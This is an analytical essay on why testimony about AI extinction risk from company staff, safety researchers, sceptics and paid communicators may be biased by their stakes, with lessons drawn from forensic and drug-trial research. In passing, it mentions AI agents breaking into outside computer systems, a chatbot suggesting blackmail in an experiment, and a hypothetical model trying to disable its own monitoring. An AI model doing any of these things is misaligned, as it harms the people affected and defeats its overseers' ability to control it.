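# Expert testimony on AI risk from people with a stake in it: how incentives and selection bias it, and how interview studies can allow for that

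## Who is asked about AI risk, and why their stake in the answer matters

Researchers, journalists and governments who want to know how dangerous artificial intelligence could become mostly ask people who build it, study its dangers or campaign about it. The gravest outcome they ask about is existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a comparably permanent and severe loss of human control over the future. Most of the people who can answer in any detail also gain or lose depending on what the public believes, and this became openly disputed in September 2026.

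On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. He had spent about three years doing AI research there and at its rival OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. His posts, quoted at length in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic researcher quits over 'out of control' AI fears*, accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence, meaning systems that outdo people and build their own successors. He wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end ...". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (making an AI system pursue the aims its makers intend), replied within minutes that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. According to Los Angeles Times' *Will 'Coxon Day' save us from AI destruction?*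 (2026), Coxon's post drew more than 150 million views.

*The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) named Samuel Marks, also of Anthropic, and Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, among the other insiders who agreed. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reported that Christiano now saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. A Pentagon official dismissed the warning as a doom loop. *AI leaders clash over safety fears* (Martindale, 2026) reported that Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, called the worries "made up".

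Much of the criticism concerned the speakers more than the claim. According to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), sceptics have long seen such warnings as a way to make the companies' products seem all-powerful. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, told Forlini that many people in AI safety "usually have an agenda to push" (*AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, 2026). He meant adherents of effective altruism, a philosophical movement with a strong interest in risks to humanity. LeCun himself runs an AI company, AMI Labs.

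### Why the question falls to interested people

An insurer can estimate the chance of a flood by counting past floods, but there are no past extinctions by AI to count. The optimists in Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* point instead to nuclear power, population growth and the Y2K computer bug, all of which inspired forecasts of doom that failed because people adjusted and fixed problems as they arose. But the two camps disagree about whether superhuman AI belongs on that list, so the list cannot supply a frequency that both would accept. Hubinger's 10% is therefore a degree of belief. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* objected to such estimates because people were putting probabilities on things for which they had no framework.

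The pool of experts is narrower still because a few companies hold the most advanced systems and decide who may examine them before release. TechCentral.ie's *So, we're back to 'AI killing us all'* reported that Anthropic had refused to submit one of its models to the UK's AI Security Institute for pre-release testing. The public learns what staff say to one another about their unreleased work mostly when somebody leaves. Coxon, for instance, said that colleagues at Anthropic spoke of the next year or two as "crunch time", according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*.

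Insiders do not know everything that matters, either. Talking Points Memo took up a point from Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the industry, that most of the AI developers who expect a catastrophe know very little about the fields in which they imagine it beginning. An engineer may understand how a model behaves in training but have no idea how hard it is to spread a pathogen, and a virologist will have the opposite gap. No single witness understands the whole question, and a study that excluded everyone with a stake in the answer would lose most of the people who understand part of it.

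The experts asked about AI risk also include university researchers, many of whom are not paid by an AI company. They still have grants and reputations at stake, and the most prominent have taken public positions on the risk. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, have both warned of catastrophe for years.

### Testimony, advocates and conflicts of interest

Here, testimony means anything a person says that others may take as a reason to believe it, from a questionnaire answer to a post on X. Some testimony reports what the speaker has seen or heard, such as Coxon's statement that senior researchers express fear in private, which a colleague could confirm or deny. Hubinger's figure is a forecast, which nobody can check yet.

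An advocate is someone who works or campaigns to reduce a risk and is also asked how large it is. Hubinger is an advocate by profession, and Coxon has been one since he resigned. The wider term "interested witness" covers anyone who gains or loses from what others believe about the risk, whether that person raises alarm or calms it. LeCun and Huang, whose company sells the chips developers use to train their models, are interested witnesses as much as Hubinger is.

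A conflict of interest is a circumstance that could sway a person's judgement, such as pay, shares, funding or a public position, whether or not it does. Coxon left Anthropic before any of his equity there vested, but he kept shares in OpenAI. At a Stanford event in November 2026, a professor of political science pressed him on whether those shares undermined his credibility. Coxon agreed that they were "blood money" and said that he liked money, according to NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro*. The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* reported that a few days later he promised to give their full value to AI safety organisations. He had a conflict of interest from the day he first posted, even if the shares never affected what he wrote. The direction of any bias is unclear, because he was calling for political action to slow the company whose shares he owned.

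### Four faults that people run together

The objection "They would say that" can mean at least four things, and a study that addresses one may do nothing about the others.

The most direct of these is lying, which means saying something one believes is false. Hubinger would have lied if he had privately put the chance at one in a million but posted 10% to make Anthropic's products sound formidable. If Huang meant "made up" literally, he was alleging a lie. Researchers can check for lying by finding out what the speaker said when the claim brought no advantage. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* cites a long debate about the dangers of superintelligence from October 2013. Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, took part in it before either Anthropic or OpenAI existed. He is therefore unlikely to have invented his warnings later, though this doesn't show whether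 he was right in 2013.

A strategic statement is an answer that the speaker chooses for its effect on the audience rather than to report a belief. It can be true but incomplete, as when an executive who fears extinction tells a newspaper that AI "brings risks as well as benefits" and leaves out the fear. Coxon alleged that many executives and senior researchers do this, choosing phrasing for the press that sounds sensible and admitting to fear in private. He was describing people who understate the risk, whereas sceptics usually suspect them of exaggerating it. This is one man's account, and he was himself trying to persuade an audience. Still, it suggests that interviewers can weaken the incentive to answer strategically by changing the audience, either by promising anonymity or by comparing what people say in public with what they say in confidence.

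Anonymity does not correct motivated judgement, in which what a person would like to be true, or is rewarded for believing, shifts a sincere belief. That person would give the same figure in private. In his Jacobin essay *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour does not doubt that Coxon and Hubinger speak in good faith. He objects that the belief justifies the work, on the reasoning that if conscientious people do not build the dangerous thing, worse people will. LeCun, who has a new AI company to run, has a comparable reason to find the fear absurd. Neither observation proves that anyone's judgement has shifted. Sincere insiders have at least got a forecast wrong before. Newcomer's *David Sacks' Warning About Anthropic Regulatory Pleas Misses the Mark* recalls the self-driving car researchers who convinced themselves, and then the public, that the technology would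 soon be everywhere. To detect a motivated shift, a researcher has to compare the speaker's views with those of well-informed people who do not have the same stake, or check forecasts that events will soon settle.

An unrepresentative sample can mislead even if every speaker is honest and clear-headed. Marks wrote that "AI developers" believe their technology could cause human extinction, and that in general the more senior they are, the more it worries them. He may well have described his colleagues at Anthropic accurately. But Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to start it, and the company has always presented itself as the safety-minded one, so its staff are a poor guide to developers in general. Coxon's own posts also suggest that developers' views vary. He wrote of what "the people building AI" believe, but also that many at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes".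 Interview studies can address this problem by defining the group, drawing names from a full list of its members, and recording who declines.

If a researcher sent an anonymous questionnaire to everyone at Anthropic and everyone replied, staff would have less reason to adjust their answers for the public. But the researcher still wouldn't learn whether working there had changed their beliefs, or anything about developers elsewhere.

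### What a survey can show, and what an interview can

In a survey, researchers ask many people the same questions in the same words and count the replies. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 1,580 researchers, most of them academics, who had presented papers at large AI conferences. According to Astral Codex Ten, more than half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the species. If the respondents resemble the wider group and understand the questions in the same way, researchers can use a survey to estimate how common an opinion is and to compare groups.

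The count doesn't show what each respondent meant by their number or their reasons for giving it. One person's 10% may refer only to extinction, and another's to any permanent loss of control. Respondents may also have made different assumptions about whether governments will intervene.

Researchers usually use semi-structured interviews to get at them. The interviewer brings a list of topics and asks open questions, but may change the order or ask what a word meant, depending on the answers. Interviews with journalists are looser than research interviews, but the September statements show how much a follow-up can change. In a later post, reproduced in HuffPost Greece's *Πάνω από 10% η πιθανότητα η ΑΙ να «σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»*, Hubinger added that he thought the risk from present models was low and that he was worried about superintelligence arising from AI systems that improve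 themselves. Coxon told CNN that there was no risk of extinction "right now". He had accused both companies of acting irresponsibly, yet he told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. He feared what competitive pressure would lead the companies to do later. A reader with only the original posts, or a researcher with only a percentage, could easily have missed all of this.

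Interviews give more depth than surveys but cover fewer people. Interview studies tend to involve a few dozen people at most, often those the researcher could reach. If 15 of 20 interviewees expect a catastrophe, the researcher has learned that the view exists among such people and how they argue for it, but the 75% is not a reliable estimate for the field. The two methods work well together when researchers use interviews first to discover what people mean, then word a survey accordingly.

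### A motive does not refute a claim

The genetic fallacy is inferring that a claim is false from facts about where it came from. Newcomer describes an argument, popular in Silicon Valley and championed by the investor David Sacks, that Anthropic asks for regulation because regulation would shut out new competitors. Even if that is entirely correct, the models could still be dangerous, since a company can profit from saying something true. The same reasoning applies to LeCun, who blames badly designed test environments for the summer's incidents, in which AI agents broke into outside computer systems. An engineer can check that explanation against the incident reports, and LeCun's ownership of an AI company is irrelevant to that check.

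A speaker's motive matters when listeners have nothing to check and must take the speaker's word. If Huang would call the fears invented whether or not they were, hearing him say so should not change a listener's opinion. It would be a mistake to treat his denial as a reason for alarm, or a self-serving warning as evidence of safety. Talking Points Memo saw this mistake among left-leaning critics, who answered Coxon with a reflexive "they're just trying to scare us", and thought the response flattered the critics' assumptions.

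A speaker's position can also mislead in the other direction. The science writer Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, complained that the press had barely examined where the September claims came from and had assumed that the people making the technology must know best. Building a model makes someone more credible on how that model behaves, but adds much less to their credibility on whether a hostile system could take over a weapons laboratory. The extinction forecasts depend on both questions.

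## What different groups gain or lose by what they say about AI risk

In 2022, Evan Hubinger was warning that AI might kill everyone. He was three years out of university and worked for an obscure nonprofit, and hardly anyone noticed. When he gave a similar warning in September 2026, he led a team at Anthropic, which was preparing to go public at a valuation of more than $1 trillion. His post drew tens of millions of views, according to Reporter.gr's *AI: Πόσο ρεαλιστικές είναι οι προβλέψεις για αφανισμό της ανθρωπότητας σε 10 χρόνια;*, which retells a Washington Post report. His opinion had changed little, but he now had far more to gain or lose by stating it. To judge how interests might bias an expert's answers, an interviewer needs the expert's career history as well as their current job title.

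### Safety researchers on grants

For about ten years, rich donors from the technology industry put hundreds of millions of dollars into persuading elite institutions that the risk of extinction from AI deserved their attention, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026). A researcher who lives on this money has both financial and social reasons to say that the risk is large. Their income depends on the donors continuing to believe it, so publishing a convincing argument that the danger was negligible would weaken the case for their own salary and their colleagues'. It would also disappoint friends who had organised their working lives around the problem.

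Defenders of AI safety research answer that people who can do research on language models could earn far more by building them, and that safety was a fringe subject until recently. An engineer whose grant runs out can also usually find other technical work. And it is easy to make the same accusation against climate scientists and nuclear analysts, whose jobs also depend on people taking a danger seriously, or against AI developers, whose jobs depend partly on people not worrying about one.

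The salary argument is good evidence about why someone entered the field, especially if they did so before it had money or prestige. It is much weaker evidence about that person's motives ten years later, when they may have a reputation and a staff to defend. Loss of status is therefore a more plausible source of bias here than loss of livelihood. The critics have identified a motive but have not shown how much it affects anyone's judgement, which would take experiments to measure.

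Grants may also make researchers less critical of AI companies. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Jaan Tallinn, an early Skype employee, are among the safety movement's most influential donors, and both invested early in Anthropic. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and now runs a nonprofit that warns about AI, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that many people in the movement risk being "too cozy" with AI companies and too reluctant to propose anything that would hurt the companies much. A grantee could have reason to describe the danger as enormous and Anthropic as comparatively responsible.

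Policy researchers face a milder version of this. Semafor reported that OpenAI was giving think tanks money and credits to use its models. One funded project, by the conservative American Enterprise Institute and the liberal Urban Institute, concerns AI's disruption of the American workforce. Even if such funding changes no findings, it can draw researchers towards studying AI's effect on jobs and away from studying loss of control.

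### Staff at AI companies, and those who leave

Employees of AI companies often hold shares that vest, or become theirs in stages. A government pause or a failed flotation would cost them money, so they have a reason to sound calm about AI risk, or at least to stay silent. TheZvi's *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* describes cultural pressure on current staff not to discuss extinction, and says that some, especially at Anthropic, also lack permission to discuss it. It gives this as the reason former employees dominate a set of interviews that the nonprofit Palisade Research released. Hubinger's post is an exception to this silence among current staff.

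Safety staff also have a reason to sound worried, because their influence inside the company depends on it. A team whose findings are always reassuring will struggle to get more people or computing power. The same researcher may therefore gain by sounding alarmed in an internal meeting and calm in a newspaper. That would produce much the same gap between private and public talk that Jacob Coxon described when he resigned from Anthropic, even if the private statements were the exaggerated ones. An interviewer who promises confidentiality shouldn't assume that private statements are true.

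Owning shares in an AI company does not determine what staff say about its politics, either. At a meeting in May 2026, OpenAI employees pressed Chris Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer, about its links to Leading the Future, a political fund that has opposed strict AI laws. Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* describes the meeting as tense. Jason Wolfe, an alignment researcher at OpenAI, said openly that he disliked much of what he had heard about the fund.

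People who resign give up some of these interests and acquire others. Kokotajlo refused to sign a non-disparagement clause, which forbids a former employee to criticise the company, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in equity, according to Astral Codex Ten. Such clauses discourage criticism, and an outsider can't easily tell whether a silent former employee is contented or has signed one. Coxon left Anthropic after little more than four months, two months before his first shares would have vested, according to Huxiu's *谁在给我们制造 AI 焦虑* (2026), which cites Axios.

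Speaking out can also bring rewards. Big Technology, a newsletter about the industry, points to podcast appearances, book deals and jobs at lobby groups, but adds that these do not invalidate the warnings. Huxiu, drawing on a CNN interview, reports that Coxon polished his resignation post with friends in a shared document and arranged for people to help circulate it. This is evidence that he chose his words strategically, but it is little evidence of whether he believed them, since a sincere person who expected to be heard only once would also draft with care.

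People who leave AI companies have very different interests. Josh Engels left a safety team at Google DeepMind for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, so he stayed in a field that exists because of AI risk. Robert O'Callahan resigned from Google, where his team was designing chips to make AI faster and cheaper. He said AI was already progressing too fast, and his job there had not depended on a safety budget.

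Former employees may also return to the company they left. Paul Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 to found an alignment nonprofit, and in September 2026 he joined the company's board and its safety committee. Anyone hoping for such a post has a reason to keep criticism polite. Christiano still repeated his fear of rapid AI self-improvement when he joined the board, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

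### Academics and their peers

University researchers with no company post have no stock offering to protect, but they need the respect of the colleagues who review their papers and grants. Fear of ridicule can lead them to overstate or understate the risk, depending on what those colleagues think. The Philadelphia Inquirer wrote that most experts in academia and industry see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to the whole species. An academic who predicts extinction may look unserious in a department that holds this view, while one who joins a laboratory devoted to AI safety may feel awkward admitting doubts about the danger.

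The most senior researchers also have their pride at stake. When Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio warn that deep learning could destroy humanity, they make their own work look worse, but they also present it as one of the most consequential inventions in history. It is hard to say which effect is larger, and an interviewer who asks only about grants will miss both.

### Sceptics who run or invest in AI firms

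Sceptics with AI companies have the most obvious commercial interest, because governments that feared extinction might slow their business down. Yann LeCun's company is worth about $3 billion, according to Astral Codex Ten. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu run Mechanize, the AI firm that published their essay *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025). The essay opens with their critics' charge that their work will destroy the world. They complain that the safety community has no standard argument for them to answer. That may be fair, and a reader can check it by looking for one, but they would have good reason to say it even if it were unfair.

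Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the software company Palantir, accuses effective altruists of trying to take control of AI away from ordinary Americans, as The Free Press Journal reported. He compares them to Sam Bankman-Fried, the crypto founder who promised to give his fortune away to protect humanity and went to prison for stealing from customers. But the company sells AI-centred software, and The Texas Tribune (2026) lists Palantir's co-founder Joe Lonsdale among the backers of Leading the Future. Dismissing people for suspicious motives would therefore rule out Sankar as well as the safety movement.

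Sceptics of AI risk who work at AI firms need customers and investors to believe that AI is powerful enough to be worth the money, and regulators to believe that it is under control. Saying that AI will be transformative but safe serves both purposes, so their firms may have no incentive to be modest about what AI can do.

### Company heads and Andrew Ng's three motives

Chief executives of AI companies that warn about AI risk have the most complicated incentives. They own large stakes in their companies, answer to investors, negotiate with governments and must keep staff who may leave if they think the company is careless. Andrew Ng, who founded DeepLearning.AI and co-founded the online-course company Coursera, thinks that on balance these executives benefit from alarm. NDTV Profit (2026) reported that he described three motives at a summit in New Delhi.

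A company can gain in three ways from saying its product could end the world. The first is publicity, since people talk about a company that says this. The second is investment. Ng called the extinction claim ridiculous but thought it an effective way to convince investors that the technology must be very powerful. The third is regulation. A company that has spent billions of dollars on a model faces a serious competitive threat when somebody else releases one free on the internet, and frightened regulators might suppress the free version. This is the charge of regulatory capture, in which companies use rules meant to restrain them against their competitors.

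Ng also noticed a less discussed incentive. A company whose AI system does damage would like to say "my rogue AI did it". Talk of machines with wills of their own may therefore help companies escape blame for ordinary negligence. Unlike the other motives, this one grows stronger after an accident.

Ng reasons that these companies spread alarm because it would help them. This shows that they have a conflict of interest, but to show that the conflict produced the warnings, he would need evidence such as a change in what executives said once they had something to sell. Ng also has an interest in the question, since he makes his living teaching people to use AI and would lose some of his audience if they came to fear it. He did concede that there is "important engineering work to be done" to control AI systems.

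### Scott Alexander's reply

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, responded to all these theories in October 2026. He first pointed to experts whom AI companies don't pay, citing the survey by Grace and colleagues, in which most respondents were academics and many took the risk of extinction seriously. If companies had made up the fear to sell products, people with nothing to sell should be less worried.

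This is good evidence against invention. Alexander also says that company staff are no more likely to raise the alarm than outsiders or former employees, but he doesn't give the matching figure for staff that this claim needs. He describes Hinton and Bengio as unaffiliated in 2023. Hinton worked at Google until that year, as Alexander mentions, and left so that he could speak openly, according to jai in *Will AI kill everyone?*. He is better counted among those who resigned. Once he had left, he had no Google salary to protect, so his warnings are still evidence against a sales motive, but Bengio is a better example of an expert from outside the industry.

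Alexander also cites what the executives said before they had AI companies. He mentions the 2013 debate in which Dario Amodei took part, and he quotes Sam Altman. In February 2015, ten months before he started OpenAI, Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Elon Musk called AI "our biggest existential threat" in 2014 and was inclined to favour regulatory oversight. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, Amodei spoke of an arms race in which developers neglected safety. He hired a policy adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of laboratories to prevent such a race. Hedley recalled that Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president, kept asking how the company would raise more money and win.

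The early record is evidence against a recent sales motive, but it doesn't rule out other motives. Altman wrote in 2015 that regulation would ideally slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys, and he may well have counted himself among the good guys, since he was about to found a laboratory. He could also have had the company in mind already, since it was founded only ten months later. Amodei may have wanted the respect of the people he was debating with. An executive can also hold an old and sincere belief but choose when to voice it and which remedy to recommend based on commercial advantage.

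Alexander also calls such plots "incredibly dumb". Big Technology makes a similar argument on commercial grounds. AI is already unpopular in the United States, and politicians used the Anthropic researchers' warnings to call for hearings and pauses just when OpenAI and Anthropic needed fast growth to justify their valuations before going public. TheZvi adds that companies that wanted the public to hear about extinction would not discourage their staff from talking about it.

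Both arguments are strong against the idea that companies want as much alarm as possible. They are weaker against the idea that a company wants a moderate amount, enough to bring in rules that small rivals can't afford to follow but not enough to stop data centres being built. Such a company would want its chief executive to issue the warnings and everyone else to keep quiet, which is compatible with what TheZvi describes. A company might also try to stir up alarm even if the plan were foolish. Dame Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the UN, told the BBC that some of the alarm could be marketing ahead of the companies' stock market debuts, whereas Big Technology expects it to harm them. Investors' reactions could help show who is right about the effect, but not what the executives intended.

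The industry's political spending is harder to reconcile with a joint plan to win regulation. Leading the Future began in 2025 as a $100 million network to support politicians friendly to AI, according to Fortune (2025). Brockman and his wife have given it $25 million, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz have given $25 million each, Transformer reported. Anthropic is the only disclosed donor to a rival group, Public First Action, according to Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement*. The motive Ng describes, to win regulation, could therefore apply to Anthropic but hardly to the industry as a whole. Anthropic's donation is weak evidence of that motive, because leaders who believed their own warnings would have made it too.

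### Paid communicators

On 5 September 2026, three days before Coxon resigned, the German physicist Sabine Hossenfelder published a video saying she had been offered money to tell her viewers that AI will kill them. According to Huxiu, a lobbying agency that would not say who was paying had already written the script, which specified which papers to cite, which warnings to repeat and how much fear to show. She declined. She also said that other people pay for cheerful messages about technology, and that creators seldom disclose either kind of deal.

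Huxiu names neither the agency nor its client and includes no reply from them, so the story depends on Hossenfelder's account. She too has an audience that rewards striking stories. But she turned down a fee, and parts of what she describes resemble programmes that safety groups advertise openly.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter control of advanced AI, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that it had funded 30 projects by content creators. Its application form mentions spending of $100,000 a month. In September 2026, the institute's *Digital Media Accelerator* gave priority to content about loss of control, harmful incidents and the industry's race to replace people. It also requires creators to disclose the institute's support, unlike the offer that Hossenfelder described.

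ControlAI, a British nonprofit, has an obvious reason to pay creators. Its own YouTube videos drew just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026, while one paid collaboration drew 1.6 million. Sponsors can also heavily influence the content. Frost and Miotti openly state in *RA x ControlAI video* that Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's founder, helped write a script for the channel Rational Animations and that ControlAI gave extensive feedback on it. A programme on the funding site Manifund offers creators briefs and quality control, and spreads topics for ControlAI and the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit. According to Huxiu, the Center for AI Safety advertised a social media job at $120,000 to $160,000 a year to build an "amplifier network".

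Some sponsors set a quota for content about AI but leave the opinion to the creator. The Frame Fellowship in San Francisco required its fellows to devote 60% of their output over eight weeks to AI's impact on society, which could include automation at work as well as catastrophe. Frame's *The quest to find the next big communicators in AI safety* reports that its 11 fellows made more than 260 pieces, with an estimated 7 million views. Hank Green, whose science channel took ControlAI's sponsorship, still said that he leaned towards thinking it "silly" that AI would kill us. An interviewer who knows about a fee can ask about it, but can't infer the creator's opinion from it.

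Audiences reward alarm even when no sponsor does. Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI safety, released one about an experiment in which a chatbot suggested blackmail, and it did badly at first. He then changed "blackmail" to "murder" in the title, using a detail from Anthropic's paper, and the video reached 10 million views. Shapira (2026), in *Anthropic's AI Went on a Hacking RAMPAGE, Leopold's Fund CRASH*, discussed the summer's break-ins by AI agents and asked for donations in the same broadcast. Donations partly fund Shapira's programme, so bad news about AI gives it a better opportunity to ask for them.

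Campaigners also have a reason to talk about risks other than extinction. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans working on AI safety, found that the public ranks existential risk below job losses and damage to relationships. The Future of Life Institute's advertising campaign, which had an initial budget of up to $8 million, featured carpenters, farmers and parents. The institute also quoted a mother whose 14-year-old son killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot. Huxiu accepts that her grief is genuine but objects to the lobbying built around it. Her testimony is evidence about harm to children, not about extinction.

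On the industry's side, Build American AI, a nonprofit funded by Leading the Future, offered TikTok creators $5,000 a video to say that safety rules would make America lose the technology race, according to Huxiu's summary of a WIRED investigation. Transformer found that the nonprofit also spent $500,000 to $600,000 on advertisements to collect the names of supporters, whom it then described as "grassroots". The group later admitted that one of its contractors had run anonymous accounts on X under false identities.

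Accounts differ on whether OpenAI has funded Build American AI. Nathan Leamer, the group's director, told Transformer that OpenAI was one of four entities that funded his work. Leading the Future replied that neither it nor its affiliates had ever received money from OpenAI. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Really Doesn't Like the Attention Its Co-Founder's Political Donations Are Getting*, OpenAI has said that its leaders donate personally and that the company has given nothing to such political funds. Leamer's statement contradicts these denials, unless he was counting Brockman's money as OpenAI's.

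Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* (November 2026) suggests that hidden payment is common on this side. It traced tracking links to a marketing firm called Urban Legend and concluded that the firm had probably paid more than 80 influencers to promote articles about AI. Most of the articles favoured the industry or the Trump administration's policy, some attacked "AI doomers", and three took a cautionary view of AI. Few of the posts disclosed a sponsor. The evidence of payment is circumstantial, because it comes from the links and how the firm is known to work. Urban Legend declined to comment. Model Republic also belongs to the Midas Project, a watchdog that campaigns against the conduct of AI companies, but it has published its data, so readers can check the links.

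## How far a stake shifts expert judgement, and what disclosure does about it

An interviewer who knows that an expert has a motive still doesn't know how much to discount the expert's answer. To find out, researchers have to vary the motive and measure how much the judgement changes. Psychologists have done this with expert witnesses in criminal cases, and medical researchers have compared thousands of drug trials by who paid for them.

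### The forensic allegiance experiment

In American trials each side may hire its own psychologist to assess how dangerous an offender is, and prosecution experts tend to give higher scores than defence experts. This gap may arise simply because lawyers pick experts who already lean their way. Daniel Murrie, Marcus Boccaccini and colleagues ruled out this explanation in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013) by randomly assigning the side each expert would believe they were working for.

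The researchers offered forensic psychologists and psychiatrists free training in two standard tests, and the trainees agreed to come back and score case files for $100 each. One, the PCL-R, measures psychopathic traits and relies heavily on the assessor's judgement. The other, the Static-99R, estimates the risk of reoffending more mechanically. According to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, 118 people from 15 states signed up and 108 returned three weeks later. A retired lawyer told half of them that he worked for the prosecution and half that he worked for the defence, and gave each group a 15-minute pep talk for that side. Everyone scored the same three files from real cases, and some scored a fourth. Only four people guessed that the job wasn't real.

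In all three main cases, the experts who thought they were working for the prosecution gave PCL-R scores about three points higher on average. In ordinary research, two assessors score within two points of each other 92% of the time. Murrie and colleagues reported effects of up to d = 0.85, where d is the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread of scores within a group. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average prosecution expert in that comparison scored the offender higher than about 80% of the defence experts did. The researchers also paired every prosecution expert with every defence expert, as a trial might. The prosecution's expert scored the offender more than six points higher in 29% of the pairs, while normal variation would produce such a gap in fewer than 3%. Scores on the Static-99R, which leaves less to judgement, differed less.

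Both groups earned the same fee, so the difference between them came from whose side the experts thought they were on or from what the lawyer told them, not from the amount of money. A researcher who joins an AI company or a safety nonprofit hears one side of the argument for far longer than the 15 minutes these experts spent with the lawyer. But the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them* notes that some of the experts showed no bias, so an interviewer can't subtract a fixed amount from everybody's answer.

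Experts also choose which side to work for. Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, asked 206 forensic psychologists whose requests they would accept in death penalty cases. Eighteen would work for the defence, or for the defence and the court, but never for the prosecution. Their support for capital punishment averaged 2.0 on a nine-point scale, compared with 3.3 among the 140 who would work for any side. Disagreement between opposing experts in court may reflect both this choice and the allegiance effect, and the same may be true of disagreement between an AI company's staff and its critics.

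Later attempts to produce the allegiance effect have had mixed results. Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, report that Sauerland and colleagues induced it with letters from opposing lawyers, but that Arbiyah and colleagues failed with the same letters. In their own experiment, 159 psychologists and students read an ambiguous case of suspected child abuse for the defence, the alleged victim's lawyer or the court. Their ratings of the allegation's credibility did not differ significantly between the three groups, though the difference was close to significance (p = 0.06). The effect is real in some settings, but its size in one experiment does not reliably predict its size in another.

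### Who pays for drug trials

*Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other sponsors. Those papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. The industry-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as the others to report that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37).

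The usual checks for faulty trial design did not explain the difference. A company can run a flawless trial against a weak rival drug, or leave a disappointing trial unpublished, and a reader who checks only the published methods will find nothing wrong. *Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias, Study Sponsorship* found a similar pattern in a very small set of reviews of artificial sweeteners. Three of the four reviews sponsored by sweetener makers reached favourable results, compared with one of 23 without industry money, yet the sponsored reviews scored no worse for methodological quality.

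Some of the bias comes in when researchers interpret their results. Lundh and colleagues found that conclusions agreed with results less often in sponsored studies (a ratio of 0.83). *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* found that animal studies of statins, the cholesterol drugs, showed larger benefits when industry had not paid for them. But 18 of the 19 industry-sponsored studies concluded in the drug's favour, compared with 21 of the 28 others, a difference that chance could just about explain. Interviewers can guard against this bias by asking experts what they have observed before asking what they conclude from it.

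Nobody assigned the sponsors at random, so this is weaker evidence of cause than the forensic experiment. Companies presumably prefer to pay for trials of drugs they have good reason to think will work, and the figure of 1.27 would include any effect of that preference. But the figure comes from thousands of real studies with money at stake, conditions that a laboratory experiment can't reproduce.

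### White hat bias

People can also distort evidence for a cause they think is good. *White Hat Bias* (Cope and Allison, 2009) gave this bias its name and defined it as distorting information "in the service of what may be perceived to be righteous ends". Its examples came from obesity research on claims that sugary drinks are harmful and that breastfeeding is protective.

One analysis looked at how later papers had cited two studies of sugary drinks. Fewer than a third reported the overall findings accurately, and more than two-thirds exaggerated the evidence that drinking less would reduce weight. This summary comes from the American Beverage Association, whose members sell the drinks and which had good reason to publicise the result, but anyone can check the count against the papers. Carelessness alone would probably have produced mistakes in both directions, though the citing researchers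 could have copied the exaggeration from one another. Two studies in one field also can't show how common the problem is elsewhere.

*Is There an Academic Bias against Low-Energy Sweeteners?* offers an admittedly speculative explanation for why scientists without company funding might lean against industry. It suggests that nutrition researchers gain little by siding with industry, and may face stigma or lose places on expert committees if they do.

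A campaigner against AI would show white hat bias, the distortion of evidence for a good cause, by citing an experiment in which a chatbot suggested blackmail without mentioning the artificial conditions that led to it. An engineer who believes that AI will cure cancer also has a good cause, and could play down the dangers just as sincerely.

### How a sincere judgement shifts

Suppose a company's new model tries to switch off its own monitoring during a test. An executive who hopes to release the model looks for reasons the test was unrealistic and stops after finding one. A safety researcher accepts the result at once, but would have searched just as hard for flaws if the test had been reassuring. The executive's criticism is fair, and so is the result the researcher accepts, but both people are biased because they hold unwelcome evidence to a stricter standard than welcome evidence.

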